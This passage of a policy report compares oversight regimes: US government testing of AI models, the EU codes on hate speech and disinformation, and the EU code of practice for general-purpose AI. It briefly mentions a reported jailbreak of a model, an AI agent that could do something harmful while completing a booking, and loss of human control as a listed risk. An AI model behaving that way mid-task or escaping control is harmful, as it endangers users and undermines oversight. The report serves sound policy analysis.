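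The Federation of American Scientists objects in particular that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from developers. The check would use up some of the 30-day window, but the Federation considers the delay manageable.

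A government that holds a company's unreleased model and helps choose its first customers also gains political leverage. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute told O'Brien that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it is clashing with, such as Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic tried to stop the military from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge blocked the restrictions.

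The White House replies that it is not overseeing all new models, and the order requires protection for developers' confidential information. The public record does not show that the export controls on Fable 5 were retaliation, since the reported jailbreak gave officials another reason to act. But as long as the criteria remain secret, a company that suspects unfair treatment has no published standard to appeal to.

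The dispute also concerns CAISI's independence. According to the Associated Press, officials recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others argue that closer ties to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which it clearly needs.

Some critics worry less about government pressure than about testers' lack of power to stop a company from releasing a model in which they have found a serious danger. Defenders of the voluntary approach can fairly cite OpenAI's one-day repair as evidence that cooperation is quick, and the Fable 5 dispute as evidence that compulsion can be clumsy. But companies could make the documented repairs in days or weeks and then keep selling the product. None of these cases shows what a developer would do if testers found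 a problem that it could fix only by giving up a launch.

Export controls are a poor way to fill this gap. They can remove a model from the market, but they are designed to control who may receive American technology, and they give testers no agreed standard for deciding which models are too dangerous to release.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. A government team may see a nearly finished model for a few weeks, while an embedded evaluator could follow the model's training, read the records of internal tests and notice if the company ignored a warning.

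This kind of access is especially useful for AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate them, told the Associated Press that testing only the final result can miss serious mistakes. An agent might book the right flight but do something harmful along the way, and only a record of every step would reveal it.

The companies control the arrangement, however. The Associated Press points out that they can limit what the evaluators see or skip their evaluations. The signatories of the White House accord will also choose their own auditors.

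Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asks what role remains for government testing if companies hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a private evaluator normally lacks access to classified intelligence, and a government agency does not depend on the developer for its income. That financial independence is of little use if the agency cannot publish what it finds.

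## The EU codes on hate speech and disinformation

Since 2016, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has tested how well companies follow its hate speech code and published most of the results for each company. It later brought that code, and another on disinformation, under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which places binding duties on online platforms. Companies had first signed both codes voluntarily, so their reaction to the change shows which promises they were willing to have audited.

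### A promise to review notices within a day

The Commission presented the hate speech code with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube on 31 May 2016. It covers speech that EU countries already had to treat as a crime, namely public incitement to violence or hatred against groups such as ethnic and religious minorities. In the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2016), the companies agreed to ban such content in their own rules and set up clear procedures for handling notices about it. Their core promise was to review most valid notices within 24 hours and, if necessary, remove the content or block access to it.

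"Most" means more than half, so a company could keep this promise and still leave 49 of every 100 notices unread for a week. The code did not require companies to remove any particular share of reported posts.

Michalon (2025), in *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*, explains how the Commission checked the promise:

1. For about six weeks, civil society groups and a few public bodies look for posts that they believe are illegal under national law.
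2. They report each post with the tools available to any user, without saying who they are.
3. If the company ignores the notice, they report the post again through a channel reserved for "trusted flaggers", organisations whose expertise the company recognises.
4. They record whether and when the company replied, and whether it removed the post.
5. The Commission combines the records and publishes the results.

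Twelve organisations took part in the first round of monitoring and 36 in the seventh. By then or soon after, eight more companies had joined the code, including TikTok and LinkedIn. The Commission called the code self-regulation, but Michalon argues that it was co-regulation from the start because officials helped to negotiate the text and designed the monitoring. Co-regulation seems the more accurate term.

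### Eight rounds of monitoring

The table combines the Commission's publications with three outside summaries. Wahl's *Application of Code of Conduct Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online Positive* covers the third round, EUbusiness' *Brussels welcomes speedier Facebook, Twitter responses to hate speech* (2019) covers the fourth, and Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026) covers the latest.

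| Results published | Notices reviewed within 24 hours | Reported content removed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| June 2017 | 39–58%, depending on the company | 59% |
| January 2018 | 82% | 70% |
| February 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90.4% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 62.5% |
| November 2022 | 64.4% | 63.6% |
| April 2026 (new method) | 57.7% | 60.6% |

The Commission held no monitoring rounds between 2022 and late 2025, while it negotiated a revised code with the companies. It warns that the latest results cannot be compared with the earlier ones.

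It is hard to tell how much of the large rise to 2020 was due to the code, because nobody had measured the companies across the EU before they signed, and the code was not the only pressure on them. In June 2017 Germany passed a law that required large platforms to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours, with fines of up to €50 million. Much of the improvement in review times came in the following six months. But the removal rate had already doubled before the law passed, so the code probably deserves some of the credit.

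The decline is harder to explain. EU negotiators agreed on the DSA in April 2022, in the middle of the seventh round, so the threat of a law may have stopped motivating companies once the law was certain, though the monitoring data cannot confirm this.

Removal rates also differed widely between companies. The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) shows that Facebook's rate rose from 28.3% in the first round to 87.6% in the fifth, then fell to 69.1% in the seventh. Twitter's never reached 50%. TikTok reviewed notices faster in 2022 than in 2021, but its removal rate dropped from 80.1% to 60.2%.

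### What the monitoring can and cannot show

The monitoring groups choose which posts to report, so their notices are not a random sample of hate speech. A group that works on antisemitism will report different posts from one that works on hatred of Roma. The results also depend on how the groups send their notices. In 2022 the removal rate was 25.4 percentage points higher for posts reported through trusted channels than for posts reported through ordinary ones. Given the number of notices of each kind, this implies rates of about 83% for trusted channels and 58% for ordinary ones.

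Trusted channels carried 24% of the notices in 2022, compared with 45% in the first round in 2016. If the share had still been 45%, the overall removal rate for 2022 would have been about 69% instead of 63.6%, with no change in how each company treated each kind of notice. A five-point change between rounds may therefore mostly reflect which channels were used rather than how the companies acted.

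Companies also had a good idea of when a round was under way, because the Commission told them the approximate period and a sudden burst of reports would have been another clue. One participant told Michalon that nobody in the relevant departments took sick leave or holidays during the test. When he asked the groups how accurately the official reports reflected platforms' normal behaviour, their average answer was 2.7 out of 5 in both 2019 and 2022.

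Some of the groups tested this suspicion by running their own rounds at other times. In the sCAN project, most platforms removed less content within 24 hours than they had during the official exercises. In another project, OpCode, platforms assessed 98% of reported content in Estonia and Slovakia but only 2% in Romania. The samples were small, with 48 to 122 notices per country, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. The groups had an interest in showing that platforms did too little, but they used much the same methods as the official rounds.

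A removal rate doesn't show how many decisions were correct. Suppose groups report 100 posts, of which 80 are illegal, and a company removes 64. Those 64 could all be illegal, or they could include all 20 lawful posts and only 44 illegal ones. The Commission would publish 64% in both cases, and a company that removed everything would score 100%.

In 2022 Facebook disagreed with the reporting group in 15.5% of cases but left 30.9% of the reported content online. Disagreement about the law or Facebook's rules can therefore explain only about half of the content it left up.

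None of these rates measures how much hate speech users saw. Mor and Shany point out in *Something Old, Something New* that platforms now find much of it with automated tools before anyone reports it. Meta put the share it found this way at 94.7% in 2020, up from 52% in 2018. A test that relies on notices therefore covers only a small part of how platforms moderate hate speech. Mor and Shany suggest regularly measuring the hate speech that remains accessible on each platform, which would be much closer to an outcome measure.

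### Removal without a court

A government that wants to suppress a post normally needs a law and, if the author objects, a court. Critics of the hate speech code argue that it let officials avoid both. Under the 2016 text, companies reviewed notices first against their own rules, which often prohibit more than the law does, and against national law only "where necessary".

A group might, for instance, report an insulting but lawful post as illegal hate speech, and the company might remove it under its own rules. No judge would have reviewed the post, and its author would have no official decision to challenge. The Commission would not have ordered the removal, but it had asked for the promise, organised the tests and published each company's score. It could also propose a law if the scores were poor.

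The Commission replied, in a text carried by EUbusiness, that the code is not a legal document and gives governments no right to take down content. It added that nobody can use the code to make companies remove lawful speech. EUbusiness also reported that the Commission presented the 2020 removal rate of 71% as evidence that platforms respected freedom of expression and avoided removing posts that might not be illegal.

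The first part of this reply is legally correct, but the critics object to informal pressure, which needs no legal force. The second part is hard to reconcile with the Commission's other statements. The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2020) describes Twitter as "not in target" because it removed only 35.9% of reported content, although the code set no target for removals. Two years later, the Commission's *EU Code of Conduct against online hate speech* (2022) listed a lower removal rate among the disappointing results. A company could reasonably conclude that officials wanted more removals.

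No one knows how much lawful speech was removed as a result, because the monitoring never checked whether removals were justified. The DSA now gives users some protection by requiring platforms to explain removals and handle appeals. But the revised hate speech code still lets companies judge a post by their own policies, the law or both. Mor and Shany object that democratic lawmakers should set the limits of speech. They also want very large platforms to review nearly all notices within 24 hours, which could increase the pressure to remove lawful posts unless safeguards were also strengthened.

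### The disinformation code

Most disinformation is lawful, so a code against it can rely less on removing content. The EU's disinformation code instead asks companies to keep advertising money away from people who spread falsehoods, act against fake accounts, label false claims, work with fact-checkers and give researchers data.

Platforms and advertising associations signed the first version of the disinformation code in 2018. According to *But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024), the Commission and other reviewers complained that some commitments were vague, none had measurable objectives, and nobody independently checked platforms' claims. If one company reported how many fake accounts it had removed worldwide and another reported how many advertisements it had rejected in a single quarter, a reviewer could not tell which had done more, or whether either had acted in a particular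 member state, such as Poland.

The 2022 revision tried to fix this with 44 commitments divided into 128 measures. Most measures require signatories to answer questions in words, and some also require figures, often for each EU country. Under Commitment 27, for example, platforms promise to share sensitive data with researchers vetted by an independent body. They must report how much funding they gave that body and how many projects received data. Large platforms complete the same template every six months. Each signatory chooses which commitments to accept, and Australia's disinformation code allows a similar choice.

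A permanent task force runs the code. Its members come from the signatories, the Commission, a group of national media regulators and the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers. The regulators designed the reporting template in consultation with the signatories. According to EDMO, the code's participants set up a rapid response system before the 2024 European elections that let signatories such as fact-checking groups alert platforms to urgent threats to the vote.

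The task force had less success with "structural indicators", which were supposed to measure whether the code reduced disinformation. It was due to publish the first set within nine months of the signing but did not produce a workable proposal in time. The company TrustLab piloted one possible measure, the share of search results for common disinformation keywords that contain false or misleading claims. The pilot covered only three countries, and most people see posts in a personalised feed rather than by searching for them.

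Some of the code's commitments mainly require companies to take part in the task force. Mündges and Park note that outsiders without access to meeting minutes or interviews cannot judge how seriously a company does this.

### How well the platforms reported

Mündges and Park examined the 859 pages of reports that five companies published in early 2023, the first under the revised code. Two researchers independently checked each section for missing answers and data, then scored the response to each measure as poor (1), adequate (2) or good (3). The lead authors settled any disagreements.

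| Company | Measures with missing or incomplete answers | Measures with missing or inadequate data | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 44% | 53% | 2.1 |
| Meta | 52% | 65% | 2.0 |
| TikTok | 43% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Microsoft | 54% | 59% | 1.9 |
| Twitter | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

Some answers did not address the question. When asked about tools that help users think critically about information, Meta described an Instagram campaign on privacy settings and screen time. Some figures were also hard to believe. TikTok reported that fake accounts equalled 0.0067% of its monthly users, or about one in 15,000, while Meta estimated that about one in 20 accounts on its platforms was fake.

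Companies scored lowest on support for researchers (an average of 1.6) and fact-checkers (1.7). They scored highest on political advertising (2.2), but three of the five had opted out of most of that section, saying they banned such advertisements. The study did not test whether the bans worked.

The scores measure the quality of the reports, so a company could do useful work and describe it badly, or do little and describe it well. EDMO's second study, *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025), came closer to testing the work itself. It rated four companies' reports for the first half of 2024 on eight commitments and checked their claims against outside sources where possible. Of the 32 ratings, four were high, 16 partial and 12 low. Microsoft received a low rating on every commitment, though Botan and Meyer advise readers to consider the particular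 risks of its services.

They also surveyed 91 experts, whose opinions did not always match the ratings. TikTok had the best compliance ratings, with two high and six partial, but the experts considered its support for fact-checkers very poor. A company can evidently write a fairly complete report about work that the people it is meant to help do not find useful.

### Twitter's exit

Twitter left the disinformation code in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought the company. Its only report under the revised code had many empty sections, and some of the text appeared to be copied from Twitter's website. The code had no penalty for leaving or for submitting a bad report.

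The company, now called X, was still subject to the DSA. In December 2023 the Commission opened formal proceedings against it, partly over its measures to counter information manipulation. Two years later the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching the DSA by misleading users with its paid verification badges, keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to public data. The fine was not a penalty for leaving the code. X remains a signatory of the hate speech code, which requires much less.

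### What a signature means under the DSA

The Commission made the hate speech code part of the DSA's framework in January 2025. The disinformation code followed on 1 July, nearly five months after the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which represents national regulators, had endorsed it. Both codes are still voluntary, but the DSA gives a signature legal significance in several steps:

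1. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the serious risks that their services create. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections or public debate.
2. They must take reasonable measures to reduce those risks, and the DSA lists adherence to a code as one such measure.
3. The Commission can invite a company to join a code, and the company may refuse.
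4. If a company refuses without a proper explanation, the Commission can take this into account when it decides whether the company has broken the DSA.
5. An independent auditor, paid by the company, checks each year whether a very large platform has kept the commitments it signed.
6. If the Commission finds a breach of the DSA, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Whether a company keeps its commitments under a code does not by itself determine whether it complies with the DSA. But a code gives the Commission and auditors a detailed benchmark for an otherwise very general duty. The EU uses its code for general-purpose AI in a broadly similar way.

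This arrangement includes outside checks backed by a possible penalty, both of which Responsible Care lacked for most of its history. It also gives companies a reason to promise less. A platform that signed up to 100 measures but carried out only 80 would have 20 failures in an audit. It could avoid them by withdrawing from those 20 measures beforehand, without changing its conduct.

### Commitments dropped before conversion

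Platforms made this kind of withdrawal shortly before the disinformation code came under the DSA. In January 2025 the Commission published updated lists of the measures each service had accepted. Democracy Reporting International, which campaigns for democratic rights, compared them with the 2022 lists in its *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025) and calculated an overall reduction of 31%. The table gives its figures for seven of the services.

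| Service | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures accepted in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Advertising | 79 | 42 | −47% |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| YouTube | 77 | 58 | −25% |
| Google Search | 70 | 55 | −21% |
| Instagram | 113 | 96 | −15% |
| WhatsApp | 33 | 30 | −9% |
| Messenger | 34 | 31 | −9% |

Support for fact-checkers declined most visibly. According to Democracy Reporting International, YouTube, Google Search, Google's advertising business, LinkedIn and Microsoft's Bing withdrew from all commitments to cooperate with them. Botan and Meyer gave Google two of their four high ratings for its work with fact-checkers in early 2024, but Google had abandoned those commitments by the time their study appeared in June 2025.

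LinkedIn said the measures were "not proportionate to the risk profile of LinkedIn". This is plausible for a professional network, and a code with 128 measures will always include some that do not suit every service. The same reason is less convincing when a large video platform drops fact-checking. The withdrawals came just as Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, so US politics may have contributed, along with the prospect of audits.

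The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), which represents fact-checking organisations, complained that companies were abandoning commitments they had long ignored while still presenting themselves as active signatories. EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) nevertheless calls the code itself fit for purpose. Platforms pay some fact-checkers, so the network has a financial interest in these commitments, but the companies' own lists confirm the withdrawals.

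The hate speech code kept its main commitment when it came under the DSA, and all of its signatories stayed, perhaps because they could already meet its target. Under the revised version, companies must still review a majority of notices within 24 hours, but they need only use their "best efforts" to reach 67%. On average, they had exceeded 80% in four consecutive rounds.

Companies also gained more control over the test. Mor and Shany report that both the Commission and the platforms must approve the groups that send notices, and that the platforms have the final say. The selection process is confidential. The code also provides for suspending a group if platforms successfully dispute many of its notices or it makes many errors. This may discourage careless reporting, but it gives companies considerable influence over the groups that test them.

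### Results from 2025 and 2026

The first monitoring round under the revised hate speech code ran from 3 November to 12 December 2025, and 41 organisations sent 3,356 notices. Only Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube received relevant notices. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) says that these platforms kept their commitment to review a majority of notices within 24 hours. Overall, they reviewed 57.7% in that time, which met the minimum but was well below 67%.

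All platforms except X said a significant share of the notices contained errors or were open to dispute. Many errors arose because groups had used the wrong reporting channel, which does not mean the posts were lawful. At TikTok, only 241 of 362 notices counted as valid. TikTok removed 83.8% of the content reported through designated channels and 67.7% of that reported through ordinary ones.

The International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH), which coordinated the groups, separately analysed more than 2,000 cases and found that YouTube had reviewed only 19.9% of notices within 24 hours (INACH, 2026). This seems to contradict the Commission. But INACH saw no sign of review for 74% of its notices to YouTube, and the same share received no feedback. YouTube may have reviewed some of those posts and left them online without telling anyone. INACH's data also left out two organisations.

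INACH describes platform responses that a simple removal rate may not capture. X, in particular, sometimes blocked a post in one country while leaving it visible elsewhere. This may satisfy that country's law, but monitors then have difficulty telling what the platform has done. In Malta, platforms removed none of the reported text or video in Maltese, even when the groups that reported it supplied translations.

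Ordinary users may get a much slower response than the official rounds suggest. The Slovak group digiQ found that platforms removed over 85% of illegal content reported through expert channels (INACH, *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*). When it used Facebook's ordinary reporting system, the median wait for a review was 41 days. TikTok's median was half an hour, but nearly 80% of the content stayed up. The official target measures only how quickly platforms review reports, so it doesn't reflect TikTok's decisions to leave content up.

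Platforms have filed their first reports under the disinformation code since it came under the DSA. The reports cover July to December 2025 and, according to the European Commission, include measures on elections and the war in Ukraine. Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* (2026) explains that the code's new status makes signatories' commitments subject to audit.

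Fact-checkers have noticed little benefit so far. *Accountability in name only* (2026) surveyed experts in 21 EU countries and found that they had little insight into how their work affected platforms' decisions. Others have begun to measure disinformation themselves. EFCSN's *The Great Retreat* (2026) describes a study led by Science Feedback that measured how common misinformation was on six major platforms. The structural indicators were supposed to provide this kind of evidence.

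The Commission does not appear to have fined any platform for breaking a commitment in either code. It would have to prove a breach of the Digital Services Act to impose a fine, and a company that has withdrawn from a commitment can argue that it reduces the same risk in another way.

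## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The code for general-purpose AI had a legal basis from the start, unlike the EU codes on hate speech and disinformation. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on all providers, the companies that develop general-purpose models and put them on the EU market. The code, published in July 2025, gives providers one way to show that they meet those duties.

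### The duties behind the code

Since 2 August 2025, providers have had to document their models for the authorities and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act places additional duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, or basic calculations. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) notes that this threshold covered every frontier model at the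 time.

These duties are general. The Act does not specify how thoroughly a company must test a model or how much risk is too much, and the code is meant to supply that detail.

### Who wrote it

The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Thirteen of them developed the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including companies, academics and civil society groups, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). One working group covered transparency and copyright, and three covered safety and security.

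Participants commented on successive drafts in writing and in working group meetings. Model providers also had their own workshops, according to the third draft (European Commission, 2025). That draft, from March 2025, left out key performance indicators, so there are no agreed figures for judging whether a signatory keeps its promises.

In April 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that the workshops gave large technology companies privileged access to the drafters. Civil society groups had to make their case in crowded online meetings. The Commission justified the workshops by saying that providers were the code's main addressees, and it had promised to share the minutes with the other participants. Companies know things that drafters need, such as how long a test takes, but reading the minutes afterwards is a poor substitute for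 answering a company's claims in the room.

The final text makes the most advanced developers report to a regulator and open their models to outside evaluators, so it does not look like one that companies wrote for themselves. Companies may still have influenced the drafters to weaken a stricter earlier version.

The code was due in May 2025 but came out on 10 July, three weeks before the duties took effect, as Andrews reported for the privacy association IAPP. Companies therefore had little time to study it before deciding whether to sign.

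### The three chapters

Under the transparency chapter, a signatory fills in a standard form for each model with details including its design, intended uses, training data and energy use. The signatory keeps the form up to date for at least ten years and, on request, gives the relevant parts to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rules for these models. Companies that build on the model can also ask for information and should normally receive it within 14 days. The code encourages signatories to publish the documentation but does not require it. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

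The copyright chapter mostly concerns web crawlers, the programs that collect training data. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signatories must not get around paywalls and must obey machine-readable instructions that exclude crawlers. They also take technical steps to keep models from reproducing protected works, and give copyright holders a contact point for complaints.

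Neither chapter covers the public summary of training content, which the Act requires separately. A company could carry out every measure in the code and still break the law by failing to publish that summary.

The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described it in July 2025 as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The chapter's ten commitments build on the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul, and also entitle a regulator to read those frameworks.

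### From a risk to a report

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, set out the process it must follow:

1. The developer identifies the model's systemic risks. Four are always on the list: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for others.
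2. It writes scenarios for each risk. For cyberattacks, one might be a criminal gang using the model to shut down a hospital's network.
3. It tests the model with state-of-the-art methods, including open-ended tests for unexpected abilities. It then estimates the probability and severity of harm, either in numbers or in words such as "moderate".
4. It compares the results with risk tiers that it has defined in its framework. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached.
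5. It applies a safety margin, in case the tests missed something or attackers get past the safeguards.
6. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.
7. By the time it releases the model, it gives the AI Office a Model Report.

The size of the safety margin can determine whether a model needs the stronger safeguards. If the developer sets its upper tier at solving 50% of a set of hacking exercises, a model that solves 43% counts as having reached the tier with a margin of 10 percentage points, but not with a margin of 5. The developer chooses the exercises, the tier and the margin, but must justify its choices to the AI Office.

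In the Model Report, the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that conclusion. The report includes the results of all relevant tests and, for each test, at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random selection makes it harder to show only flattering examples. The developer may redact the report only where national security law requires it, and must normally send an update every six months for its most capable models.

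The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model goes on sale. It may allow a developer acting in good faith to deliver the full version up to 15 business days late, as long as the developer submits an interim report on time.

Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is no riskier than one already assessed. Signatories normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. The code requires these evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. The White House accord of September 2026 has no such definition of independence.

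The deadline for a first report on a serious incident involving a model depends on the harm. It is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

The rule on unacceptable risk makes no exception for developers whose competitors are pressing ahead. Anthropic adopted roughly that exception in its own policy in February 2026. A signatory might get the same result by redefining "acceptable", but it would have to tell the AI Office how and why it had changed its framework. This is stricter than the voluntary pledges, although its effect still depends heavily on whether the AI Office challenges weak explanations.

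### What a signature is worth

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. *AI Act*, an analysis by the French law firm UGGC Avocats, calls this a presumption of compliance. However, the code itself says that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so it falls short of a full safe harbour.

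A company that does not sign the code has the same legal duties and must show by other adequate means that it meets them. For example, it could compare its practices with the code and explain any differences. UGGC Avocats reports that the Commission announced stricter checks for non-signatories. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

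The EU code of practice gives signatories only one exclusive benefit, a fairly small one: an easier relationship with the regulator. The text is public, so any company can copy its methods without signing.

### Who signed and who did not

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters:

- **Large technology companies and well-known AI developers:** Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and ServiceNow.
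- **Other signatories:** AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias and WRITER.

xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. The list was longer at first, since Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 signatories on 1 August 2025. The large companies that Euronews named were all still there a year later, so the departures were among lesser-known organisations.

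Nine of the 16 companies that made the original Seoul commitments have signed at least the code's safety chapter. That is a reasonable result given that the code's obligations are far more detailed than the Seoul commitments, but the seven companies that have not signed include Meta, Samsung and China's Zhipu.

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The second complaint has some basis, since the Act does not prescribe risk tiers or random samples of test results. But a code that only repeated the Act would give companies no guidance. Even without signing, Meta must comply with the Act.

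xAI said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code were harmful to innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. It must prove that it meets the transparency and copyright duties in some other way.

DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are not on the list either, and neither appears to have given a public reason. Both release many models for anyone to download, so they may see little commercial value in a smoother relationship with a European regulator. The AI Act applies to them if they put models on the EU market, but the Commission would find it very hard to withdraw copies already downloaded.

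Letting companies sign individual chapters seems to have added one signatory, xAI. Given its objections, xAI would probably not have signed if it had to accept the whole code, and it is one of the few companies for which the safety chapter matters. The option did not persuade Meta, and no other signatory has used it. It has also done less damage than the disinformation code's option to choose individual measures, which let platforms drop the commitments they found awkward, because a company that signs the AI code's safety chapter has to accept all ten of its commitments.

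More than 180 organisations have signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026), many more than have signed the general-purpose AI code. The gap probably has more to do with how many companies the labelling rules affect than with which code is better.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce model providers' duties in the first year these applied. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective steps and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Such a restriction could cost a large developer more than the fine.

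The first formal requests for information went out later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date must be closer, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August.

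According to Mondaq, one set of questions asked developers, including some of those with the most advanced models, about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. A second set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Dozens of providers had therefore apparently not met one of the duty's simplest requirements more than a year after it took effect. Incorrect or misleading answers can lead to a fine, and the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of a model if the answers are insufficient.

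Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said it had not written to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Cooperation may therefore spare a company a formal request, but the Commission did not name the recipients, so outsiders cannot tell whether the code's signatories received fewer requests than other companies.

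The AI Office had about 140 staff earlier in 2026, including 40 who worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. A panel of 60 independent scientists now supports it, and Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes new tools for complaints and whistleblowers. Whistleblowers could be especially useful because a Model Report relies heavily on what the company chooses to test and disclose.

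The AI Office also chairs a Signatory Taskforce, where signatories discuss how to apply the code consistently. The taskforce could settle ambiguities quickly, but it also gives companies regular access to the body that may later investigate them. Meta is not a member because it did not sign the code.

The Commission does not appear to have fined a model provider or formally found a breach of these duties by early December 2026. Four months is a short time for a first case, so the lack of a decision is weak evidence of how strict enforcement will be.

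### Has the code changed what companies do?

Much of the safety chapter repeats commitments that leading developers had already made. Risk tiers, tests for dangerous capabilities and safeguards linked to those tests all appeared in company frameworks before July 2025. The clearest additions are reports to a regulator, deadlines for reporting incidents and terms for outside evaluators. Most evidence that companies are honouring these would be confidential, because the code requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

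Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, two months after the code listed it as one of the four compulsory risks. This is modest evidence that the code influenced the company, since it is a single addition and DeepMind may have planned it anyway.

Independent grading offers a baseline for judging later changes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the later version of a study of the Seoul frameworks, gave Anthropic the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. Both companies have signed the code, so signing clearly does not mean that two companies manage risk equally well. If the code works, Cohere's framework should improve a lot by the next grading.

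The only direct comparison of signatories and non-signatories concerns transparency. In *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) scored the documentation of 39 models on 21 questions, each worth up to two points. The 18 models from signatories averaged 27.6 out of 42, and the other 21 averaged 26.3. The table shows five of the seven areas they examined.

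| Area of documentation | Signatories | Non-signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Use and deployment | 63.0% | 46.8% |
| Distribution and access | 76.8% | 84.9% |
| Architecture and properties | 93.5% | 100% |
| Training and data | 45.1% | 51.2% |
| Compute and energy | 5.6% | 16.7% |

Signatories did clearly better than non-signatories only on use and deployment. Dalerci and colleagues attribute this to the signatories' business, since companies that sell access to models need to tell customers which uses are allowed. Non-signatories more often release their models for download, which requires them to describe how the models are built.

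The comparison is a weak test of the code, however. Only four signatories had models in the sample, and many of those models, such as GPT-4o and Gemma 2, came out in 2024, before the code existed. The benchmark is also based on public documentation, while the code lets companies give their figures on energy and training data to the AI Office alone. A signatory could therefore meet every commitment in the transparency chapter and still score badly. The highest score, 38, went to Apertus, a Swiss model whose developers designed it with the AI Act in mind but are not listed as signatories.

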